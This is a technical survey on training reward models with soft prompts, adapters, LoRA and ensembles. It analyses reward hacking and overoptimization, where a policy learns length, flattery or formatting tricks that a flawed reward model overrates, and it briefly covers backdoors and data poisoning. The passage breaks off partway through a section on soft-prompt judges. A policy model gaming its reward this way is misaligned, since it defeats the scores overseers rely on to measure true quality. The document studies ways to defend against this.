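# Soft prompts, adapters and LoRA ensembles for robust reward models

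## Reward models, how they are exploited, and how to train only a few parameters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use reward models mostly to train other AI systems. A language model in training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of further human judgements. The system that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

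Every reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained toward high scores moves toward the answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, for example, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy then produces answers that are longer but no better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery of the user and formatting tricks as the most common form of reward hacking. When the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call it overoptimization.

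Soft prompts, adapters and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) come from an initially separate line of research on adapting a large pretrained network to a new task by training a very small share of its parameters. Since a reward model is usually a large pretrained network adapted to scoring, these methods are easy to apply to it, and they make it practical to train several reward models and compare their scores. They may also make reward models more robust. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) found that a frozen language model with a soft prompt performed better than one whose parameters were all trained when the test data came from a different domain than the training data. Optimizing a policy against a reward model also produces inputs unlike the reward model's training data, but it shifts them toward the reward model's errors, which is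 a harder test than a change of subject matter.

### From pairs of answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model.

The reward model is itself a converted language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and ends in an output layer that turns the last internal vector into probabilities for the next token. To convert it, developers remove that output layer and attach a much smaller one that turns the vector into one number. The network underneath is the backbone, and the small new layer is the reward head. If h(x, y) stands for the vector that the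 backbone computes at the last token of prompt x and answer y, the score is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of the vector and b is a constant. Training and scoring both discard the outputs at all earlier tokens, a convention that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes as standard. Some heads have more than one layer; *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives a shallow network as the typical case. The single linear layer is at least as common in work on overoptimization.

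Raters seldom supply the scores directly. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model has to turn such choices into numbers. The usual bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write y⁺ for the answer that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other. The Bradley-Terry model assumes

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

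Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs in the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the other answer's.

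The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and anyone averaging two reward models must first put their scores on a common scale. The loss also constrains scores only on answers like those in the training pairs, so the score of an answer unlike any of them is an extrapolation.

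The labels are noisy as well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on 60 to 75% of pairs. A reward model trained on such data inherits some of the disagreement.

### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization pressure.

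Researchers usually express that pressure as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. An unchanged policy has a KL of zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

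KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each possible answer a rank u, the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher. For a random answer from that policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n random ranks has the density n·u^(n−1), and because the original density is 1, this is also the ratio of new probability to old. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winning answer is −1/n, so the average of the whole expression is log n − (n − 1)/n.

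For n = 100 the result is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. For n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues had the compute for, it is 9.43 − 1.00, or about 8.4 nats. Sampling 125 times as many answers adds less than five nats, so reaching high pressure this way takes a lot of computation. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took them roughly 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

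*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as exact. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), the KL of always picking the better output. The derivation fails there because the same answer repeats among the samples. When every answer is very improbable, as with long free-form text, repeats are rare and the formula is nearly exact. For short or multiple-choice answers, it can greatly overstate the optimization pressure.

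The other method is reinforcement learning, which does change the policy's parameters. The most common algorithm in this literature, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the policy generate answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that high-scoring answers become more probable, over thousands of steps. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers subtract a penalty for its distance from the starting policy π₀:

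maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In practice PPO subtracts β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from the score of each answer, where β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the original model π₀. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). One extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 7 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, whether the point reflects real quality or a mistake by the reward model.

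### The proxy-and-gold experiment

Observing overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of answers at every stage of optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the humans with a second reward model. Most later tests of whether a reward model resists exploitation follow this design.

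They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers generated by the policy, preferring the answer it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model, without using the gold scores in the optimization.

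The proxy's score went on rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. In terms of KL, the policy has lost all its gains by four times the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

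Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues were surprised that a larger policy did not overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

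At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than runs without one, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so equal divergences do not represent equal amounts of optimization under the two methods.

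This design is limited because the gold model is another neural network, often related to the proxies, and may share errors with them that a human would notice. If the gold model also scores long answers too highly, the experiment will record longer answers as better ones. A fall in gold score is therefore good evidence that a proxy has been exploited, but the absence of a fall is weaker evidence that it has not.

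The pattern has held up on newer models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. In a simplified model, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Past K ≈ log M, further optimization brings no more gain because the data contains no more information to use. In their experiments, the best gold score grew about as fast as √log M, although log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxies. More data alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

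Larger reward models take more compute to pretrain, and larger datasets bring slowly diminishing returns. A third option is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the proxy-and-gold test with open models and found that ensembles of complete reward models reduce overoptimization, but every member of such an ensemble is another full network. Methods that train only a few parameters remove the need to train a full network for each member.

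### Four ways to train a small part of a reward model

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) divides parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods into four groups: those that insert new modules, those that unfreeze selected existing parameters, those that express the change to a weight matrix in compressed form, and those that add trainable vectors to the input. We compare their sizes using the same example backbone, which has 32 layers and internal vectors of width d = 4,096, like a typical language model with 7 billion parameters.

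The smallest intervention is to train the reward head and nothing else. The equation is the one given earlier,

r(x, y) = w · h₀(x, y) + b

except that h₀ now comes from a frozen backbone. The Bradley-Terry loss then reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two vectors, h₀(x, y⁺) − h₀(x, y⁻), one of the oldest and best-understood procedures in statistics. Because the vectors never change, the backbone has to process each training answer only once. The drawback is that the head can only reweight what the final vector already contains. If the pretrained network does not represent some aspect of quality there in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, no amount of preference data will add it.

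A soft prompt works at the other end of the network. Before its first layer, a language model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. Lester and colleagues put p additional vectors in front of these. If E(x, y) is the list of embeddings for the prompt and answer, the network receives

[P; E(x, y)]

where P is a table of p rows and d columns. Training computes how the loss depends on P, working back through the frozen network, and changes only P. The rows have the same format as word embeddings but need not match any word, so they can express instructions that no sentence would. In the experiments of Lester and colleagues the method fell well short of full fine-tuning on small models and matched it at 11 billion parameters. Li and colleagues add that soft prompts converge with difficulty and depend on the starting values and the learning rate. A poor result with a soft prompt may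 therefore reflect poor training and not a lack of capacity.

Adapters go inside the layers. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two small modules into every layer, one after the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and one after the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Each module squeezes the vector v down to a small width m, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result to full width again and adds it to the original:

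v → v + U f(Dv + a) + c

D has m rows and d columns, U has d rows and m columns, and a and c are constant vectors, so one adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. Houlsby and colleagues started D and U near zero so that the adapters barely changed the network at first. Training sometimes failed when the starting values were too far from zero. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, their adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task.

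LoRA changes the existing weight matrices without retraining them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from a frozen matrix W₀ that maps a vector v to W₀v, and add a second path:

W₀v → W₀v + (α/r) BAv

For a square matrix of width d, A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or less, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ but can alter the output along at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified network. After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Adapters slow the model down, by 20 to 30% in a test by Hu and colleagues with a small model and one input at a time.

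| Trained part | Calculation | Parameters | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head alone | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| Soft prompt of 32 vectors | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.002% |
| LoRA of rank 8 on two square matrices per layer | 32 × 2 × (2 × 8 × 4,096) | about 4.2 million | 0.06% |
| Two adapters of width 64 per layer | 32 × 2 × (2 × 64 × 4,096) | about 33.6 million | 0.5% |

The constant b adds one parameter to the first row, and the adapters' constant vectors bring their total to 33.8 million. The last three methods also need a way to produce a score. A pretrained language model has no reward head, so researchers usually train one alongside. The counts span nearly four orders of magnitude. A head with 4,096 weights and a set of adapters with 33.6 million have little in common except that both are smaller than the backbone, so general findings about "parameter-efficient"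 reward models should be treated with caution.

### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble combines the scores of k reward models. It can use their average, or a pessimistic score such as the lowest of them, on the reasoning that an answer which fools one model may not fool the rest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give the number of parameters that each kind of ensemble has to hold in memory. With M for the backbone, L for a head and A for one set of LoRA matrices, the totals are:

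- k complete reward models: k(M + L)
- k heads on one backbone: M + kL
- k heads and k sets of LoRA matrices on one backbone: M + kL + kA

With k = 5 and the example backbone stored at two bytes per parameter, five complete models occupy 70 gigabytes. Five heads on one backbone occupy 14 gigabytes plus about 41 kilobytes, and five LoRA members occupy 14 gigabytes plus about 42 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO against even three complete reward models of this size, because PPO would have had to keep all of them loaded during training. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred LoRA versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

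Ensembles differ in computation as well as memory. Heads on a shared backbone all start from the same final vector, so they need only one pass through the network for each answer. LoRA members change the calculation inside the layers, so each needs its own pass, and an ensemble of five takes about five times the computation of a single model. The separate passes let LoRA members compute different features for the same answer. Members that differ only in their heads use identical features, and Zhang and colleagues introduced the LoRA version because they expected this to limit how much such members could disagree.

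The formulas count stored parameters, but the number of trained parameters can be very different. In the shared-backbone ensemble of Zhang and colleagues, training updates the backbone together with the heads. Their LoRA ensemble also starts by fully training the backbone on part of the preference data, because LoRA performed poorly on a backbone that had not been trained to predict rewards. Such an ensemble takes little storage, but it is weak evidence about reward models that keep most of their pretrained weights unchanged.

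Developers also often use LoRA on the policy, to save memory during reinforcement learning. This is easy to confuse with using it on the reward model because the equation is the same. LoRA on the reward model affects which answers the model scores wrongly, whereas LoRA on the policy leaves those errors in place and restricts how the policy can change in response to them. A policy trained with LoRA may show less overoptimization simply because it has changed less, much as Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. An experiment on the reward model therefore has to keep the policy's training fixed and vary the reward model.

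### Accuracy and exploitability

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the rater, or the gold model, preferred. Measuring it takes one pass over a fixed dataset and doesn't require a policy. Coste and colleagues' proxy reward models reached between 60 and 75%. Errors in the test labels lower the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach, so if a quarter of the labels are wrong, it scores 75%.

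Exploitability is the loss of true quality, or the growth of unwanted behaviour, when a policy is optimized against the reward model. In a proxy-and-gold experiment, one can measure it as the drop in gold score from its peak, or as the gap between the gain in proxy score and the gain in gold score. Unlike accuracy, exploitability can only be measured for a specific optimizer and amount of optimization. For example, the same reward model can be harmless under best-of-10 but do severe damage to the policy after 3,000 steps of PPO.

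Either of the two quantities can be good while the other is poor. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd pattern that gets an enormous, undeserved score from the reward model. Such an answer appears in about one test pair in 5,000, so the flaw can lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. The pattern appears on about 1% of prompts with best-of-100 sampling and about 71% with best-of-12,500, and each time the flawed answer is selected.

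The opposite case arises in a model that Gao and colleagues analyse, where the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the proxy ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, yet selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold score by an average of half a point for every point of proxy score. The measured gold scores did fall, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers far from the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

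Accuracy may still be a useful guide in practice. Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same validation loss to be equally robust, regardless of model size and training data, and they found what they call weak evidence for this. But their proxies all shared one architecture and training recipe. A reward model with a frozen backbone and a few thousand trained weights could reach the same validation loss while making quite different errors.

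## What theory predicts for reward models with few trained parameters

Held-out accuracy gives an error the weight it has among ordinary answers, whereas optimization gives it more weight the higher the mistaken score. The earlier example of a rare, overrated answer follows a general formula. If a share p of answers is bad but gets the top score, best-of-n selects a bad one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

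If a reward model wrongly gives very high scores to a fraction p = 0.001 of responses, the chance that at least one of them appears among the samples is about 10% for best-of-100 and 63% for best-of-1,000. These errors lower accuracy on random pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the roughly 1.4 points by which chance alone shifts a measured accuracy of 70% on a test set of 1,000 pairs.

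Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, fully works out an example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimization. One proxy overrates two rare outputs that together make up 4% of answers. Under best-of-n selection with this proxy, the true reward rises to 0.68 at n = 8, falls below its starting value by n = 100 and then approaches 0.10. An ordinary accuracy test would still pass this proxy, because it ranks 94% of random pairs of different outputs correctly. A second proxy overrates the most common output, and selecting with it lowers the true reward from the start. It ranks only 21% of pairs correctly, so the same test would expose it.

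### Exponential reweighting

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also amplifies rare errors, because its optimal policy reweights answers exponentially. Written out in full, the formula mentioned earlier is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r(x, y)/β) over answers from π₀ and makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀) then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*.

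If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, the exponential splits into two factors, one for the true reward and one for the error. An error that is the same for every answer cancels when we divide by Z(x) and does no harm. For errors that vary between answers, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward. The error enters this expression through e^(error/β), the factor by which it multiplies an answer's probability. Halving β squares this factor.

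This requires little average error, as a small example shows. Suppose all ordinary answers have true quality 0 and score 0. One rare answer, with initial probability p, has quality −1, but the reward model gives it a positive score s. The optimal policy gives this answer half the time when s is about β log(1/p). With β = 0.1 and p = 0.001, a score of 0.69 is enough, and the reward model's mean squared error is 0.003. With p = one in a million, the necessary score is 1.38 and the mean squared error is 0.000006. The policy loses half a point of true quality in both cases. The KL divergence is 2.8 nats in the first case and 6.2 in the second, well within the range of the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues.

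Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, under some data distributions a reward model can reach that error and still allow a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the example above, the error that would rule out a takeover shrinks roughly in proportion to p, which is unknown for any flaw that hasn't been found.

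Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove, more reassuringly, that if the true and learned rewards are both bounded, the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers. But the constant must grow exponentially as β falls. If no answer can outscore the others by more than one point, a bad answer can make up more than half the output only if its original probability is at least about e^(−1/β). That threshold is 12% for β = 0.5 but 0.005% for β = 0.1. A low average error is therefore good evidence of safety only when the penalty is strong.

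None of these results depends on how many parameters the reward model has. Training fewer parameters can help only by changing which answers get scores that are too high, or how large the excess is.

### The case for leaving the backbone alone

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced a method related to soft prompts, suggested that preserving a language model's parameters might help it generalize to unfamiliar domains. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) described a mechanism that could explain why. They studied a network with two linear layers, a pretrained feature extractor B and a head v, so that the output is v · Bx. When gradient descent trains both layers, the rows of the update to B are linear combinations of the training inputs. The update therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble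 the training data, but not those of inputs in directions absent from the data. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

In the simplest example, the true score is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂. Suppose that pretraining has produced this sum as the single feature, and that x₂ is always zero in the training data. Training only the head gives it a weight of 1, which is correct for all inputs. If everything is trained instead, starting with a head weight of 0, the squared head weight and the squared feature weight on x₁ grow by equal amounts until their product fits the data. The head weight is then 0.79 and the feature weight on x₁ is 1.27, so the model fits its training data perfectly but counts x₂ at only 79% of its proper value. Starting the head at 3 is worse, because the model still fits the data perfectly but counts x₂ at 2.85 times its proper value.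 A policy optimized against that model would be strongly rewarded for raising x₂.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten image-classification datasets with shifted test data. Full fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 85% on ordinary test data and 59% on shifted data, while training the head alone had 83% and 66%. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not remove its disadvantage on shifted data. Training the head first and then the whole network removed it, and beat full fine-tuning by 10 points on shifted data. The two-input example shows why, since a head that starts at 1 leaves no error for the second stage to correct. Freezing has an advantage only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With poorer features or a small shift, full fine-tuning could do better on both kinds of data.

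In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied this argument to reward models, which normally start with a randomly initialized head on a backbone pretrained to generate text. They kept training the backbone but added a text-generation loss to discourage large changes to its internal vectors. A completely frozen backbone was the least accurate of the methods they compared, so the features needed some adaptation.

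A separate argument is that a reward model with fewer trainable parameters should be able to fit fewer spurious cues, such as length or a confident tone, that happen to go with preferred answers in the training data. But the trainable parameters are few relative to the backbone, not necessarily relative to the data. A linear head with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 4,096 comparisons, even a random one, if their difference vectors are linearly independent. The rank-8 LoRA in the earlier size comparison has about 4.2 million trainable parameters, which is more than the number of comparisons in most preference datasets. A reward model also needs very little capacity to learn a strong cue such as length. If the backbone already represents length in its final vector, one direction in the head is enough to reward it.

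Evidence from other tasks gives this argument little support. When *FiLoRA* (2026) removed shortcut cues from the inputs, models trained with ordinary LoRA or with prompts alone gave unstable predictions, as did fully fine-tuned models. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that the effect of low rank depends on how the training data is corrupted. LoRA was more resistant than full fine-tuning to backdoors, where an attacker plants a trigger that produces a chosen output, but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which degrades the model in general. Neither attack is the same as optimization against a finished reward model, but ordinary labelling mistakes resemble untargeted poisoning more than they resemble a planted trigger.

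### What the backbone keeps

Freezing the backbone also preserves its flaws. When no weighted sum of the final vector's entries equals the true reward, the head can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which answers are common in the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the consequence inconsistency, meaning that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers does not converge to the best parameters for the updated policy, even with more data. The paper's method retrains the reward model during optimization, giving more weight to the training answers that the current policy is likely to produce.

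Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a two-layer reward model trained in two stages, where the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. The first stage trains the lower layer to find that direction. The second freezes that layer and fits only the output weights, much like training a reward head on a frozen backbone. Their guarantee for the second stage applies only after enough neurons have found the hidden direction. The second stage also weights training examples by e^(reward/β), so that the fit is most accurate on the answers the optimized policy will favour. Lowering β makes better answers available but magnifies the remaining errors, so only a limited range of β is useful. The range is narrower when the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the observed rewards.

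In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses its input to infer which task it faces. A prompt acts as extra evidence that narrows the possibilities to one of the tasks covered in pretraining. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. A soft prompt of six vectors adapted these networks almost perfectly to a single coin with a bias of 0.2. Soft prompts could not adapt them optimally to an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, but methods that changed the weights could. By this account, a soft prompt should produce a good reward model if the backbone can already judge answers by the desired standard, and a poor one if the standard is substantially new.

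*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proved that, for a one-layer transformer, there are small datasets that no soft prompt can fit, however long it is. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that trainable prefixes can greatly change how a network distributes attention among the input tokens, contrary to a common explanation for such limits. It also found that a prefix has less influence when the input is long relative to it. If this carries over to soft prompts, 32 trained vectors may have little effect on how a reward model processes a 1,000-token answer.

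LoRA can change the features, but not necessarily enough. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two backbones, Llama and Gemma, with the same data and rank-32 LoRA. They scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and stabilized after about a third of the run. In other runs, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and with a third backbone, Qwen, a gap remained even then.

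Since Christian and colleagues did not train matching models with full fine-tuning, their experiment cannot show how much of the persistence is due to LoRA. However, they found a striking gap in the feature-preserving reward models of Yang and colleagues, which were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. They caution that this needs a targeted experiment, but it fits the theory that a method that protects useful pretrained features cannot distinguish them from unwanted ones. Similarly, *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that text generators trained with low LoRA ranks tended to retain the toxicity that the training was supposed to remove.

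### How the LoRA rank affects error

Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved a theorem about the best choice of LoRA rank. Suppose that the ideal change to a d × d weight matrix has rank r\*, and that its independent directions have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … (its singular values). Someone fits a change of rank r to n examples by minimizing the training loss. In the linear model behind the proof, the expected loss above the best achievable is of the order of

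- ½ · (the sum of σᵢ² over all i > r), if r is less than r\*
- r · d / n, up to logarithmic factors, if r is at least r\*

An update whose rank is below the ideal cannot represent all the directions it needs, which leaves some error that more data cannot remove. When the rank is above the ideal, the extra directions fit noise. With d = 512, n = 10,000, an ideal rank of 8 and all strengths equal to 1, the formulas give a total error of 2.20 at rank 4, 0.41 at rank 8 and 3.28 at rank 64. The extra error at high rank comes from minimizing the loss without regularization, and a suitable regularizer removes it.

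Arunan J trained 168 small language classifiers on 500 examples each. Validation loss was lowest at rank 8 or 32, depending on the model and task, and higher at rank 128. The increase was significant in two of the three settings. In the largest drop, accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Unstable training may explain part of that drop, because the learning rate and LoRA scaling factor stayed the same at every rank, which lets high-rank updates grow faster.

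The theorem concerns estimation error, an average over examples from the same distribution as the training data. Arunan J lists distribution shift as an open question, and adversarial selection is harder still. In the linear model, inputs are 512 × 512 matrices with independent, normally distributed entries, and the score is a weighted sum of those entries. Let E be the matrix of errors in the fitted weights. The score of a typical input is wrong by about the length of E, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an input of the same overall size has entries that line up with E, its score is wrong by 512 times as much. A well-chosen rank makes E shorter, so it should improve held-out accuracy. But the factor of 512 is the same at every rank, so the effect on exploitability depends on whether a policy can produce answers that line up with the remaining error.

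### Which errors an ensemble can correct

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that vary from model to model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as the number of models k grows, the true reward of the policy optimized against their average approaches that of the policy optimized against the correct reward. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many models. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from some training process and that, for every answer, their scores are correct on average. Systematic errors from the training process violate the second assumption, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

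Consider three members scoring three answers, of which only the first is good:

| Answer | Member scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.84 |
| Fools one member | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Fools all members | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.92 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the honest one. More members would help correct the ranking of the bad answer that fools only one member. If a fourth member scored that answer 0.8 and the honest answer 2.0, the bad answer's mean would drop to 1.85, below the honest answer's. The minimum ranks the honest answer above it with only three members. No combination in the table ranks the honest answer above the one that fools all three members. Subtracting the standard deviation increases that bad answer's lead from 1.0 to 1.08, because the members' scores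 vary less for it than for the honest answer.

Write each member's error as a shared part s plus an individual part uᵢ. The error of the mean is then s plus the average of the uᵢ. If all members have errors of variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the members' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, averaging three members removes 53% of the error variance. At ρ = 0.8, averaging three removes only 13%, and averaging infinitely many would remove only 20%. After a policy is optimized against the mean reward with KL penalty β, the shared error s still multiplies an answer's probability by e^(s/β), regardless of the number of members k.

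The contrast is greater for rare errors. Suppose each of three members gives an undeserved top score to one answer in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three make this mistake on one answer in a billion, and best-of-1,000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an answer. If their errors coincide, the chance is 63%, the same as for a single member, so taking the minimum doesn't help.

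Ensemble members that share a backbone are useful only where their errors differ, and the architecture partly determines where they can differ. Linear heads on the same frozen backbone are the least promising case. Their loss is convex, and with a small penalty on large weights it has a single minimum. Heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons therefore end up with the same weights, whatever their starting values, and the ensemble scores answers exactly as one head would. Training on different subsets of the data, using nonlinear heads or continuing to train the backbone can make the members differ. But as long as the backbone is frozen, each member gives equal scores to any two answers with the same final vector.

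LoRA members can disagree more. Each member's matrix A usually starts from different random values, and training changes A only along directions that occur in its layer's training inputs. For a direction u that never occurs there, the update's effect is BA₀u, where A₀ is the member's random starting matrix. Two members can therefore agree on familiar answers and differ on unfamiliar ones, as a pessimistic score requires. They still share the frozen matrix W₀ and usually the preference data. If the raters favoured long answers, training pushes every member to reward length, so all of them will give a padded answer a high score.

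## Tests of agreement with held-out human judgements

Researchers can test two of these predictions without optimizing a policy. A soft prompt should work well where the backbone can already judge by the desired standard. A reward head on a frozen backbone should do fairly well with little data but soon stop improving as the data grows.

### Soft prompts for language-model judges

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts for language models used as judges. A judge takes a rubric and an answer and outputs its rating as text, a digit from 1 to 5, so it needs no reward head. The data came from FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between customers and online-shop chatbots. Three people rated each chatbot reply for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers used 9,615 replies for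 training and 1,941 for testing.

They placed 32 trainable vectors before the rubric and the conversation, and trained only these vectors to make the rounded average human rating the most probable output. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 131,072 trained parameters, as in the earlier size comparison. They used two Qwen models (0.8 and 9 billion parameters) and two Llama models (1 and 8 billion) as backbones, and trained a separate soft prompt for each of the three qualities on each backbone.

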